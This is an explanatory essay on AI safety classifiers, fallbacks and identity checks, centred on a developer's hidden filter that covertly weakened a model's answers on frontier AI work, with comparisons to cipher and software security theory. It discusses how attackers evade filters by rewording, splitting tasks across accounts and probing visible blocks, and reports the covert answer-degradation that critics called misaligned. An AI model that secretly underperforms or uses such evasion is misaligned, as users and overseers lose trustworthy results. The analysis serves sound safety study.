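# Open or closed AI safety filters, and identity checks on the people who use AI models

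## What safety filters and identity checks do

Companies that offer large AI models to the public put automatic safety filters around them. A safety filter is any layer around a running model that detects requests or answers the company considers harmful, then blocks them, weakens them or sends them elsewhere. Among severe harms, companies worry most about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies also increasingly ask users to show who they are, with a passport, proof of an employer or proof of age.

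Safety filters and identity checks are connected because much of what the filters look for is dual use, meaning the same help is useful to both attackers and defenders, or to both weapon makers and medical researchers. A company that knows who is asking can filter some people less. Otherwise, it has to refuse more harmless requests to stop the same number of harmful ones. People disagree about how much of these filters outsiders should be able to see and test, whether companies should publish the models themselves, and whether identity checks improve safety enough to justify the loss of privacy.

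Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have described their filters in some detail, but outsiders mostly cannot inspect the filters themselves.

### One request, step by step

A security tester might ask a model to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a client's web server. Penetration testers do this for a living with the owner's permission, but criminals also write exploits and use them without permission.

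The response to a request can depend on the account that sends it, including any history the account has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released that September, describes a stricter setting for accounts the company rates as higher risk, under which the model refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally do. Users in a verified-access programme, who have proved their identity and their need, face looser restrictions. If a request arrives through another firm's app, the app can attach an identifier for the user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off all the app's customers.

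Next a classifier, usually a smaller AI system, scores the prompt. Running a careful classifier on everything takes a lot of computing power, so both companies first use one that needs less. OpenAI's first stage checks only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about the safety policy, identifies the category of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair at Anthropic, where roughly a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage in one version. Anthropic points out that many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because a flag there leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

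If the tester's prompt gets past the classifiers, the main model may still refuse it, because the company has trained it to refuse some requests. In biology, OpenAI trains these refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail together. Trained refusal is weak in one respect, because the model has only the conversation to go on, and a criminal can claim to have a client's permission just as the tester can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 does.

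If the model starts to answer, another check runs on the answer. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI has classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. When the activations resemble the start of a harmful answer, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks it. Anthropic's researchers moved to a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look innocent on its own. In attacks by paid testers, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. That is about half the rate, though a rate based on only two vulnerabilities is uncertain. The new design initially needed 50% more computing.

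When a safety classifier blocks a model from answering, a weaker model can answer instead, which is called a fallback. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, works this way, and its fallback at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and argued that an answer from the weaker model is a far better experience than no answer. A fallback makes each mistaken block less disruptive for the user, which makes it easier for the company to tolerate more of them.

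The last layer reviews activity after the fact. An attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions, and a check on any single message will miss the overall task. OpenAI therefore sends accounts that pass certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. It may then restrict the account, invite its owner to apply for verified access, or ban it. Such reviews require records, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for 30 days, and has promised to use it only for safety purposes.

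### Errors, thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier typically gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks requests that score at or above a threshold the company chooses. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce false positives or increase false negatives, so with a given classifier the company can only trade one kind of error for the other.

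*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares two settings of one filter. The looser setting reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 6.8 percentage points but raised the share of harmful prompts that got an answer by 3.2 points. Adding a check on the answers lowered the share of harmful prompts that got through from 6.5% to 5.6%. That check blocked 13 answers that nothing else had stopped, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. Some of the new mistakes involved violent words in fiction or sport.

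The threshold is also easy to set badly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious instructions in a model's input, explains that a classifier can generally score attacks higher than ordinary prompts and still miss many attacks when the threshold is set high enough to keep false positives rare. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tested filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that two openly released classifiers worked best with a threshold of about 0.1 and noticeably worse at the customary 0.5.

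A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, and resisted attacks better. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the system's false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. Other changes seem to reduce one error while increasing the other. When the testing organisation SecureBio tested Astra's biology safeguards, the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, but they let through 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

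Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for this. Blocking the extra requests means that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards, because a user who gets only slightly past the block reaches requests that were unlikely to do damage. The margin does not stop a universal jailbreak, which works for a whole class of harmful tasks.

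A filter with a wide safety margin also blocks harmless questions from ordinary users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and people asking about lab results or symptoms got a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from and retrained it, and biology fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85% in its tests. The drop suggests that much of the original blocking had fallen on questions the company was willing to let Fable 5 answer.

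### What can be open about a filter

When someone calls for open filters, they may mean any of five things, and a company can grant one without the others.

A company can disclose only that a filter exists, or it can also say what the filter is meant to block. Anthropic has published a long list of uses for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, sorted into four groups that range from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The tester's exploit counts as high-risk dual use, which Anthropic expects to block until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. OpenAI gives examples of what it restricts but keeps further detail in an internal report, saying that some of it could help attackers. Even a full list describes only how a company intends its filter to work, so users cannot tell from it whether a particular prompt will be blocked. Anthropic,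 for example, expects to allow many low-risk requests but acknowledges that it still blocks a large fraction of them.

Filters also differ in whether they notify the user when they act on a request. Fable 5's users see a message when a fallback happens. One filter in the same model originally worked without a message, and Anthropic apologised for it in a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

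A company can also publish the filter itself, as code or as trained weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cites Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, both of which anyone can download. Outsiders can only partly learn from these files how a filter behaves in use, because its behaviour depends heavily on a threshold that is not in the file, as the results at 0.1 and 0.5 show. A firm could also run Llama Guard inside a chat product without telling its users that there was a filter at all.

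Finally, a company can let outsiders attack the filter. OpenAI gave four private testing firms what it calls grey-box access to Astra. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could see which stage of the system had blocked each attempt. Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports from security researchers through HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws. Such testing can produce good evidence about how well a filter works, but the public sees only what the testers or the company choose to publish.

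These safeguards are separate from whether the main model is open. A model has open weights when its developer releases the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, which Anthropic keeps on servers it controls, but different safeguards. Google publishes the weights of ShieldGemma and keeps those of its main Gemini models closed. If a developer releases the main model's weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to use an outside filter.

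### What an identity check can establish

Identity verification usually means comparing a government document with a live selfie to confirm that the user is a particular real person. But the term covers checks of several facts, and a company may need to confirm only one of them.

An identity check can establish that each account belongs to a different person. Bans accomplish little if banned users can quickly open new accounts, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers can miss a harmful task when an attacker splits it across accounts. A company could in principle confirm that each user is unique without learning anyone's name. A check can also establish a user's age. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, though a prediction from behaviour is much weaker evidence than a document.

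Nationality matters mainly when a government restricts who may use a model. When the US government did so in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone. A legal name helps the company or the police pursue someone who misuses the model. To check whether a user is a virologist, the company needs evidence that a passport doesn't contain, such as a professional licence or confirmation from an employer.

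Whether the tester's work is legitimate depends on whether the target's owner has authorized it. A certified professional with ten years' experience has no right to break into a bank that has not hired them. Anthropic likewise says that legitimate and harmful cases of high-risk security work differ in who does the work and under what authorization. Authorization covers a specific task and target, so a check at sign-up cannot establish it for every later request. The company would have to see the contract, or restrict the tool to systems whose owners have agreed.

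An identity check can make an attacker less likely to be behind a request and make misuse easier to trace, but it can't establish what a person intends to do. A qualified employee can turn on an employer, and a thief can take over a qualified employee's account. OpenAI plans for threats including compromised trusted identities and use outside an approved scope, and it requires individuals who want its looser security setting to switch on stronger account protection.

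### Why the share of attackers matters

An invented example shows the effect of that change in likelihood. Out of 1,000,000 security requests, 1,000 are malicious. The filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it flags 950 malicious requests and 9,990 innocent ones (1% of 999,000). About 91% of the flagged requests are innocent, even though the filter is fairly accurate, because innocent requests far outnumber malicious ones.

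In general, if p is the malicious share of requests, c the share of malicious requests that the filter catches and f its false-positive rate, the innocent share of flagged requests is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp].

Now suppose that verification cuts malicious requests to 100 in a million. The same filter flags 95 of them and 9,999 innocent requests, so over 99% of the flagged requests are innocent. It blocks about 105 innocent requests for each malicious one, compared with 10 to 11 before.

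This is the argument for giving verified users a looser filter. Suppose the looser setting catches only 80% of malicious requests but wrongly flags only 0.1% of other requests. The table adds that setting and a case in which verification removes no attackers.

| Group and filter | Malicious requests per million | Malicious requests missed | Innocent requests flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
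|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified, strict filter | 1,000 | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Verified, strict filter | 100 | 5 | 9,999 | 99% |
| Verified, looser filter | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 93% |
| Verification removes no attackers, looser filter | 1,000 | 200 | 999 | 56% |

When verification works, the looser filter misses 20 malicious requests per million from verified users, fewer than the 50 per million that the strict filter misses from unverified users. It also bothers a tenth as many innocent people. Removing the filter would let all 100 malicious requests through, so the argument supports loosening it but not removing it.

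This reasoning assumes that verification removes attackers. In the last row it doesn't, and the looser filter misses four times as many malicious requests as the strict one did. The real result could be even worse, because a looser filter makes a verified account worth stealing or buying. Verification also has to reduce the share of users who are attackers, not just their number. If the check drives away honest users, who may dislike handing over a passport, at the same rate as criminals, p doesn't change.

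The example also assumes that the filter makes errors at the same rate in both groups. Security professionals ask for exploits and intrusion tools far more often than the general public, so the false-positive rate among them is probably well above 1%, which strengthens the case for a separate setting. But the example also treats every malicious request as equally harmful, which may make that case look stronger than it is. An attacker who can pass as a professional may be more skilled than average, and one success could do more harm than blocking many amateurs prevents.

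Attackers also don't stop after one attempt. If each try independently had a 5% chance of getting through, at least one of twenty tries would succeed about 64% of the time. But a serious attack usually takes more than one answer. For this reason, OpenAI worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer in biology, where it expects a weapon maker to need repeated, tailored help. At the same 5% chance each, five answers in a row would all get through about three times in ten million. That figure assumes the tries are independent, which they are not under a universal jailbreak, because the trick that obtains the first answer also obtains the other four.

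## The hidden filter in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new filters in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities), and the development of frontier language models, the most advanced ones. When one of the first three filters flagged a request, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead and the user saw a message. When a request concerned frontier model development, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user. Within two days, after heavy criticism, the company made this filter visible too. It also explained why it had hidden the filter, which makes the case useful for examining whether companies owe users notice when a filter acts.

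### What Anthropic disclosed

In its launch post, Anthropic described the three visible filters and promised to tell users whenever one acted. It mentioned the hidden filter only on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page safety report, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026). Anthropic also told customers in the launch post that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. That could not be true of sessions where the hidden filter acted, because that filter never caused a fallback.

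The filter targeted work such as pretraining pipelines (the software for a language model's first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many computers, and the design of machine-learning chips. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In the passage, Anthropic gave three examples of its methods. The first was to modify the prompt, so that the model receives different text from what the user wrote. The second was to use steering vectors, sets of numbers added to the model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. The third was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of parameters. Anthropic estimated in the passage how often the filter would act, but not how much worse the answers would be. In the revised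 card, Anthropic reported that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that it found no increase in distress with the version it launched.

Anthropic's original card listed the distillation filter among those that users could see. It is easy to mistake for a hidden filter because both it and the actual hidden filter were aimed partly at rival developers. Some press accounts were also unclear about how the hidden filter worked. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described it as a switch to a less capable model, but Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model.

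Anthropic expected the hidden filter to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It removed the 0.03% estimate from the card when it replaced the filter. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar figure, 0.05%, but that is the flag rate of a separate Anthropic classifier system.

Anthropic restricted this work because Fable 5 might speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. It admitted that it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop a customer who is willing to break it. The blogger mkotlikov wrote in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that a contractual ban is quite different from a model that silently sabotages its own performance. Anthropic later added a national security reason, telling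 Quiroz-Gutierrez's magazine, Fortune, that it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips.

### The reaction and the reversal

Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the episode strengthened the charge that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

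The critics disagreed about what was wrong. thezvi accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict frontier development, even if some of them were competitive, and considered only the secrecy a serious mistake. Willison disliked both the restriction and the secrecy. In a second post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), he welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, also argues against the restriction even when users know about it, comparing it to a ban on using Windows to write software that competes with Microsoft's.

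Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its top model for frontier research while weakening the model for others. Howard proposed the reverse, that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research and everyone else should have access. Howard argued that the frontier then could not advance, by definition, but a rival could advance it by using the model to overtake the leader. The rule might still slow progress, since each new leader would have to stop using its best model for frontier research. Howard's objection is about who gets the capability, so it applies to visible filters as much as to hidden ones.

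Anthropic told reporters on 10 June that it had made the wrong tradeoff, and apologised. It posted the details at 5:56 UTC on 11 June, still the evening of 10 June in California, so accounts of the reversal give both dates. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8. The API, which developers use to build products on the model, refuses flagged requests by default and states the reason. Developers can switch on a fallback instead, and the response then records the fallback. This notice goes to the developer, so the app's users learn of it only if the developer passes it on.

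Anthropic also explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard. Visible safeguards "can be probed", it wrote, so they have to be robust, and that takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests until it improved the classifiers. An export order took Fable 5 offline within days, which left little time to test that prediction.

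### The argument for hiding a filter

Anthropic's brief explanation contains an argument that would apply to many filters. The argument is that notices help attackers, who learn from each one that a wording has failed and can keep changing it until the notices stop. To withstand this, the company has to predict the likely disguises and block harmless requests that resemble them, which requires a wider safety margin and delays the release. If attackers get no notice, they don't know which wordings failed, and the company can restrict the filter to the clearest cases. Hiding the filter would then give users fewer false positives and an earlier release, with no loss of protection.

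A notice helps attackers, but a weak answer is also evidence that a filter has acted. Suppose, as an invented example, that Fable 5 normally solves 80% of a set of training problems, but only 50% when the filter weakens it. A rival laboratory would need about 25 requests to learn whether a wording triggers the hidden filter, with roughly a 5% chance of error in either direction, compared with one request if the filter were visible. The extra requests are an obstacle, but a laboratory that can afford to train a frontier model can afford them, and it can check automatically whether the resulting code runs and how fast.

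Anthropic could make the weakening harder to detect by making it smaller. If the weakened model still solved 75% of the problems, the laboratory would need about 750 requests to detect the change. But slightly worse answers would hardly slow a rival down. The secrecy therefore works best against people who ask a question once and have nothing to compare the answer with, but those people are unlikely to be building a frontier model. Anthropic had also published the policy, so any competitor who read the card knew what to test for.

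The claim about false positives is harder to assess, because companies normally learn about many of their filters' mistakes from users. Fable 5's visible filters produced complaints almost immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected reports of them a day after launch. Understanding AI's reporter asked "What is protein?" that same day and got the weaker model, but the question soon got a normal answer. When Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, it also consulted experts inside and outside the company. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

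A hidden filter shows users no message when it flags a request, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that it is accurate. Anthropic's staff could have reviewed a sample of flagged requests, but they would often have had to guess what a customer was working on.

Instead of sending an immediate message or none, a company could tell each customer once a week how many of their answers a filter had weakened. Honest customers would at least learn that something was wrong, and an attacker who had tried hundreds of wordings would learn little about which ones failed.

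### What a hidden filter costs users

After the reversal, a user who thought Fable 5 had wrongly flagged a request could click thumbs-down on the fallback, send feedback from the coding tool Claude Code, or file an appeal about an API request. All three require the user to know that the filter acted. A visible block also lets the user rephrase the question or take it to another company's model.

A user who isn't told that an answer was weakened may take it for the model's best work and build on it. In software for training models, a subtle mistake could waste a lot of expensive computing before anyone found it, and the user might wrongly conclude that the underlying idea was bad. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about researchers who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. In a post that Goldman quotes, Neyshabur imagined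 Claude "becoming a bit dumb" at the AI part of such work.

Anthropic's estimate suggests that such cases would have been rare. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted this in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026), but argued that the few people affected matter a great deal, because safety depends partly on researchers outside the leading companies understanding the technology. Lambert no longer trusted Fable 5 for professional work on building models, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". Lambert found the visible filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not used one for AI research as well.

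Hidden filters also make independent tests of a model less reliable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another article in The Batch, describes the trouble that even visible filters caused. Vals AI, a testing company, published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the filter had brought in Opus 4.8. Evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two groups, because Claude Code recorded each switch there and not in the answer. If a hidden filter gives outsiders no such record, they can't separate the results this way.

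A filter that affects 0.03% of traffic would barely change most benchmark scores. It could matter much more in tests of AI research, where a far larger share of the prompts would trigger it. FrontierSWE, for example, is a set of 17 very long engineering problems, some of which involve designing new methods for training models. If a hidden filter weakened Fable 5 on such problems, outsiders would underestimate how much the underlying model could speed up AI development, the risk Anthropic gave as its reason for the filter. Anthropic lets some external evaluators test versions of its models with fewer safeguards, but everyone else has only the public version.

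Customers also struggle to tell when a company has stopped using a hidden filter. The new fallback messages showed that a visible filter was working, but they could not show that Anthropic had switched the old one off. An outsider could get much evidence of that only by testing the model repeatedly and comparing the results with those from before the change. Lambert wrote on 11 June that the change addressed a key concern but did not fully restore trust. Goldman recalls that developers had complained earlier in the year that Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code and made it perform worse. Now that the company has admitted to weakening some answers on purpose, customers have more reason to suspect the same when they get a poor answer for ordinary reasons.

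### Whether the system card made the filter open

Anthropic had disclosed that the filter existed, what it covered, the kinds of methods it used and roughly how often it would act. Readers found the disclosure within hours, Willison credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it, and complaints led Anthropic to change the policy in less than two days. If Anthropic had said nothing, there might have been no complaints. Other companies could draw the unfortunate lesson that it is safer to disclose less.

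But the disclosure was poor notice to customers. Anyone who had read only the launch post would have expected a message whenever a filter acted. Readers of page 13 would have known this was wrong, but even they could not have told whether a particular answer had been weakened. Outsiders also could not check the 0.03% estimate, because they could not see the events it counted. The card let the public judge Anthropic's decision to have such a filter, but it gave outsiders no way to find the filter's mistakes.

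### Harder cases

Building a rival model is usually legal, and Anthropic was unsure how much harm it would cause. The case for secrecy is stronger when the danger is a biological weapon. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers and threat intelligence, and its 30-day record of traffic helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. If the company were reviewing an account because its requests together looked like steps towards making a pathogen, notifying a guilty user would prompt them to open a new account or divide the work differently.

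Most objections to the hidden filter have little force against this monitoring. It does not alter the answers, so users can rely on them and testers can measure the model. If the company wrongly suspects a user, the service stays the same until the company restricts or bans the account, and then the user knows something has happened and can appeal. Users lose some privacy, and they can't verify when the monitoring ends. Anthropic partly addresses this by announcing the retention policy to everyone and promising to log all human access to the data.

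This kind of monitoring also operates secretly under a public policy, as the hidden filter did, so that combination can't be what was wrong with the filter. The important difference is that the filter changed what customers received while letting them believe they were getting the model's full effort. It is therefore much easier to defend a duty to tell users when an answer has been changed than a duty to tell them about every act of detection.

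Whether a company may secretly weaken answers about weapons is harder to decide, because the higher stakes strengthen the case for secrecy but also make the filter's mistakes more dangerous. An attacker who follows a subtly wrong laboratory protocol loses time, whereas one who sees a refusal knows to try again. But most of the people a filter flags may be innocent, as in the earlier example of a million security requests. A vaccine researcher given the same protocol could lose months of work or have an accident, which would be far worse than being refused.

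The balance might change if human reviewers were nearly certain about one account, but by then the company could ban the user or go to the police. Secretly weakening the answers would help only if a ban would send the user to another company's model or warn a suspect during an investigation. Those are reasons to delay notice to one person for a limited time, but they give little support to a filter that secretly weakens answers for everyone it flags.

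## Secret and published defences in ciphers, software and AI filters

Anthropic hides its filter on the grounds that attackers can probe a visible one, and the debate over secret defences is much older than AI. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a good cipher should not depend on a secret design. Software engineers have argued over the same question for decades and reached a less clear-cut answer. AI filters differ from both ciphers and ordinary software, mainly in how easily an attacker can try again and in what the defender can repair afterwards.

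### What a filter has instead of a key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, a study of military ciphers. The principle now named after him is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a small piece of secret information, today usually a random number, that the sender and receiver share. If a spy steals the key, the sender and receiver can choose another and keep the cipher. If their security depended on a secret design and a spy stole that, they would have to invent a new cipher and teach it to the whole army.

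Under the principle, designers should not rely on a secret that they can't easily replace, but they don't have to publish their designs. Once a design meets that standard, publishing it has little downside and lets other cryptographers look for mistakes.

Whether this carries over to a classifier depends on whether it has anything like a key. A key works because its owner can pick it at random and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about it. A common modern key is 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, so 226,000 guesses would have roughly one chance in 10³³ of finding it. Over the same number of queries, Cunningham and colleagues counted two serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's newer classifier system. The testers did so much better than a codebreaker could because a wording that almost works suggests another that might.

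A company can keep several parts of a classifier secret and change them, but none of them works like a cryptographic key. The threshold is a single number, and an attacker can get a score below it without knowing what it is. Retraining changes the weights, but the new classifier has to block mostly the same requests, so wording that fooled the old one has a fair chance of fooling the new one. The written policy behind the classifier is the easiest part to change, but it can't be random, because it has to describe real dangers and honest customers need to know roughly what it forbids.

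The password or security device that ties a request to an account is the closest thing to a cipher's key, and it is separate from the classifier. Nobody can get around it by rewording a question, and the company can cancel it. But it identifies only the account, and a harmful request can come from a genuine account.

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that something stays secret after the design becomes public. If a company publishes a classifier's weights and threshold, nothing in the classifier remains secret. The principle is a good reason not to trust a filter just because its design is secret, but little reason to expect a filter to keep working after it is published.

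### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

Ordinary software is a closer comparison, since a program can contain flaws that no key protects. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. His later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, gave a fuller account of when this fails. "Open" here means only that flaws are easier to find, because either the source code is public or the law lets people report defects.

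The model starts with a program that contains many bugs. Testing hits bug i at an average rate of rᵢ times an hour, and the testers fix each bug as soon as they hit it. After t hours, the chance that bug i is still there is e^(−rᵢt). The expected failure rate is the sum, over all the bugs, of each bug's rate multiplied by the chance that it remains:

failure rate = Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢt) ≈ K/t

The constant K depends on the code's initial quality. The approximation holds over a wide range of t because each term in the sum is largest when rᵢ is about 1/t. The testers have probably removed the bugs that strike much more often than that, and the bugs that strike much less often add little. Most failures therefore come from bugs that take about as long to find as testing has already lasted. After 10,000 hours of testing, a program might run for roughly 10,000 hours between failures, and another 10,000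 hours of testing would only double that.

An attacker looking for a way in is in effect one more tester, so K/t is also the rate at which the attacker finds flaws. Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the company's testers had the code and the attacker doesn't, the attacker's rate falls to K/(λt), which is the advantage people expect from secrecy. But if the testers also worked without the code, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours with it. They left more bugs behind, and the attacker's rate is

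(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t,

the same as if everyone had had the code. With λ = 5, a bug that takes ten minutes to find with the code takes fifty without it, for tester and attacker alike.

Anderson compares this result with a theorem that any well-behaved auction format raises the same amount of money in ideal conditions. But when European governments sold mobile-phone frequencies, small differences in the rules earned the British a huge sum and the Dutch very little. The auction theorem is useful because it shows which conditions matter, and Anderson wanted people to read the software result the same way. The software result assumes many independent bugs, random discovery and immediate repair.

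An AI company with a closed filter hopes to keep the advantage λ, because its staff can test with full access and attackers can't. Anderson expected that advantage to fade quickly in commercial software. A few dozen insiders test the code first, then tens of thousands of users try the product without the code, and their testing soon outweighs the insiders' work even if λ is 100. An AI company might keep the advantage for longer, since it can continuously run automated attacks against its own filter. But it gets less help from outsiders, because an attacker who finds a jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret, while a user who hits an ordinary software bug doesn't. Unless the company spots the jailbreak in its logs, only attackers benefit from the discovery.

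### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson discusses more than a dozen reasons why the two sides may not gain equally. The table lists those most relevant to filters. The last column applies them to AI, which Anderson did not discuss.

| Condition | Anderson's example or argument | Likely effect on an AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Slow repair | IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them | Minor if the filter runs on the company's servers, serious if other firms have downloaded it |
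| Related flaws | After researchers published the first attacks on banks' PIN-protecting processors, many more followed | One jailbreak may work for a whole class of requests, and one retraining may stop a whole class of jailbreaks |
| New code | Most bugs are in recently added code | Each retrained version may make mistakes that the last one didn't |
| Hostile testers | Students in Germany put great effort into breaking Sky's television encryption so that they could watch *Star Trek* | Strangers may find jailbreaks that paid staff miss |
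| Care in writing | Programmers may work more carefully if they expect others to read the code | A company may set its rules more carefully if customers can check them |
| The vendor's incentives | Vendors often kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act | A company can more easily ignore a weakness that outsiders can't demonstrate |
| Many rare flaws | An attacker needs any one flaw, and the defender has to find that same one | Attackers have endless rewordings to try |

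The last of these is probably the most important for filters, and Anderson gives an extreme example. In it, a program has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one of them, and finds it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours testing will remove roughly a thousand bugs, but there is only about a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Similarly, a company could never repair a filter one wording at a time, because attackers can phrase a request in so many ways.

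Unlike the bugs in that example, a filter's mistakes are probably not independent. A classifier tends to give similar scores to similar requests, so a company that retrains it on examples of one trick can also block variants that nobody has tried yet. How well this retraining generalises to new variants probably matters more than how many jailbreaks exist. Correlated mistakes also help attackers, because a universal jailbreak can get many different requests past the filter with one trick.

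The bank processors had been in use for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had taken any notice of them. The first attacks were published in late 2000, and within a few years the technology was largely ineffective. For most of those 20 years, the lack of known attacks showed mainly that few people were looking. Outsiders who hear of few jailbreaks against a closed AI filter likewise can't tell whether it is strong or whether skilled people haven't attacked it yet.

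Theory can't show how large these effects are. Anderson asked for studies of programs that had split into an open version and a closed one, so that researchers could compare how each improved. A comparable experiment on filters would give one group of attackers the weights and another only the chat window, and measure how long each took to get a harmful answer. Defenders would need the same two kinds of access, since the theory is about the difference between attackers and defenders.

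### What attackers learn and how far repairs reach

In Anderson's model, tests differ only in how hard the bugs are to find. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, started instead from two contradictory clichés. Computer scientists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire thought each could be right in its own setting and built a model to explain when.

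The model rates its variables as high or low, without numbers, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). One variable, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, because people under surveillance see nothing happen and so have nothing to learn from. The number of attacks also matters. Someone who discovers that a chatbot blocks a certain wording loses a few seconds and can easily try again, whereas an army that discovers a hidden minefield by walking into it suffers heavy losses and may not get a second try.

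By this reasoning, an ordinary chat filter is poorly suited to secrecy. Attackers can easily try again, learn something from each attempt, and post what works for others to copy. Monitoring that leaves answers unchanged is much better suited, because it gives attackers no response to learn from. OpenAI has made some attempts harder to repeat. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users who try to find child sexual abuse material now get a warning and lose access for 24 hours. They still learn that the attempt failed, but can't immediately try again from the same account.

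Secrecy can also help a company's sales without making anyone safer. Swire discussed this competitive motive in a follow-up, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises.

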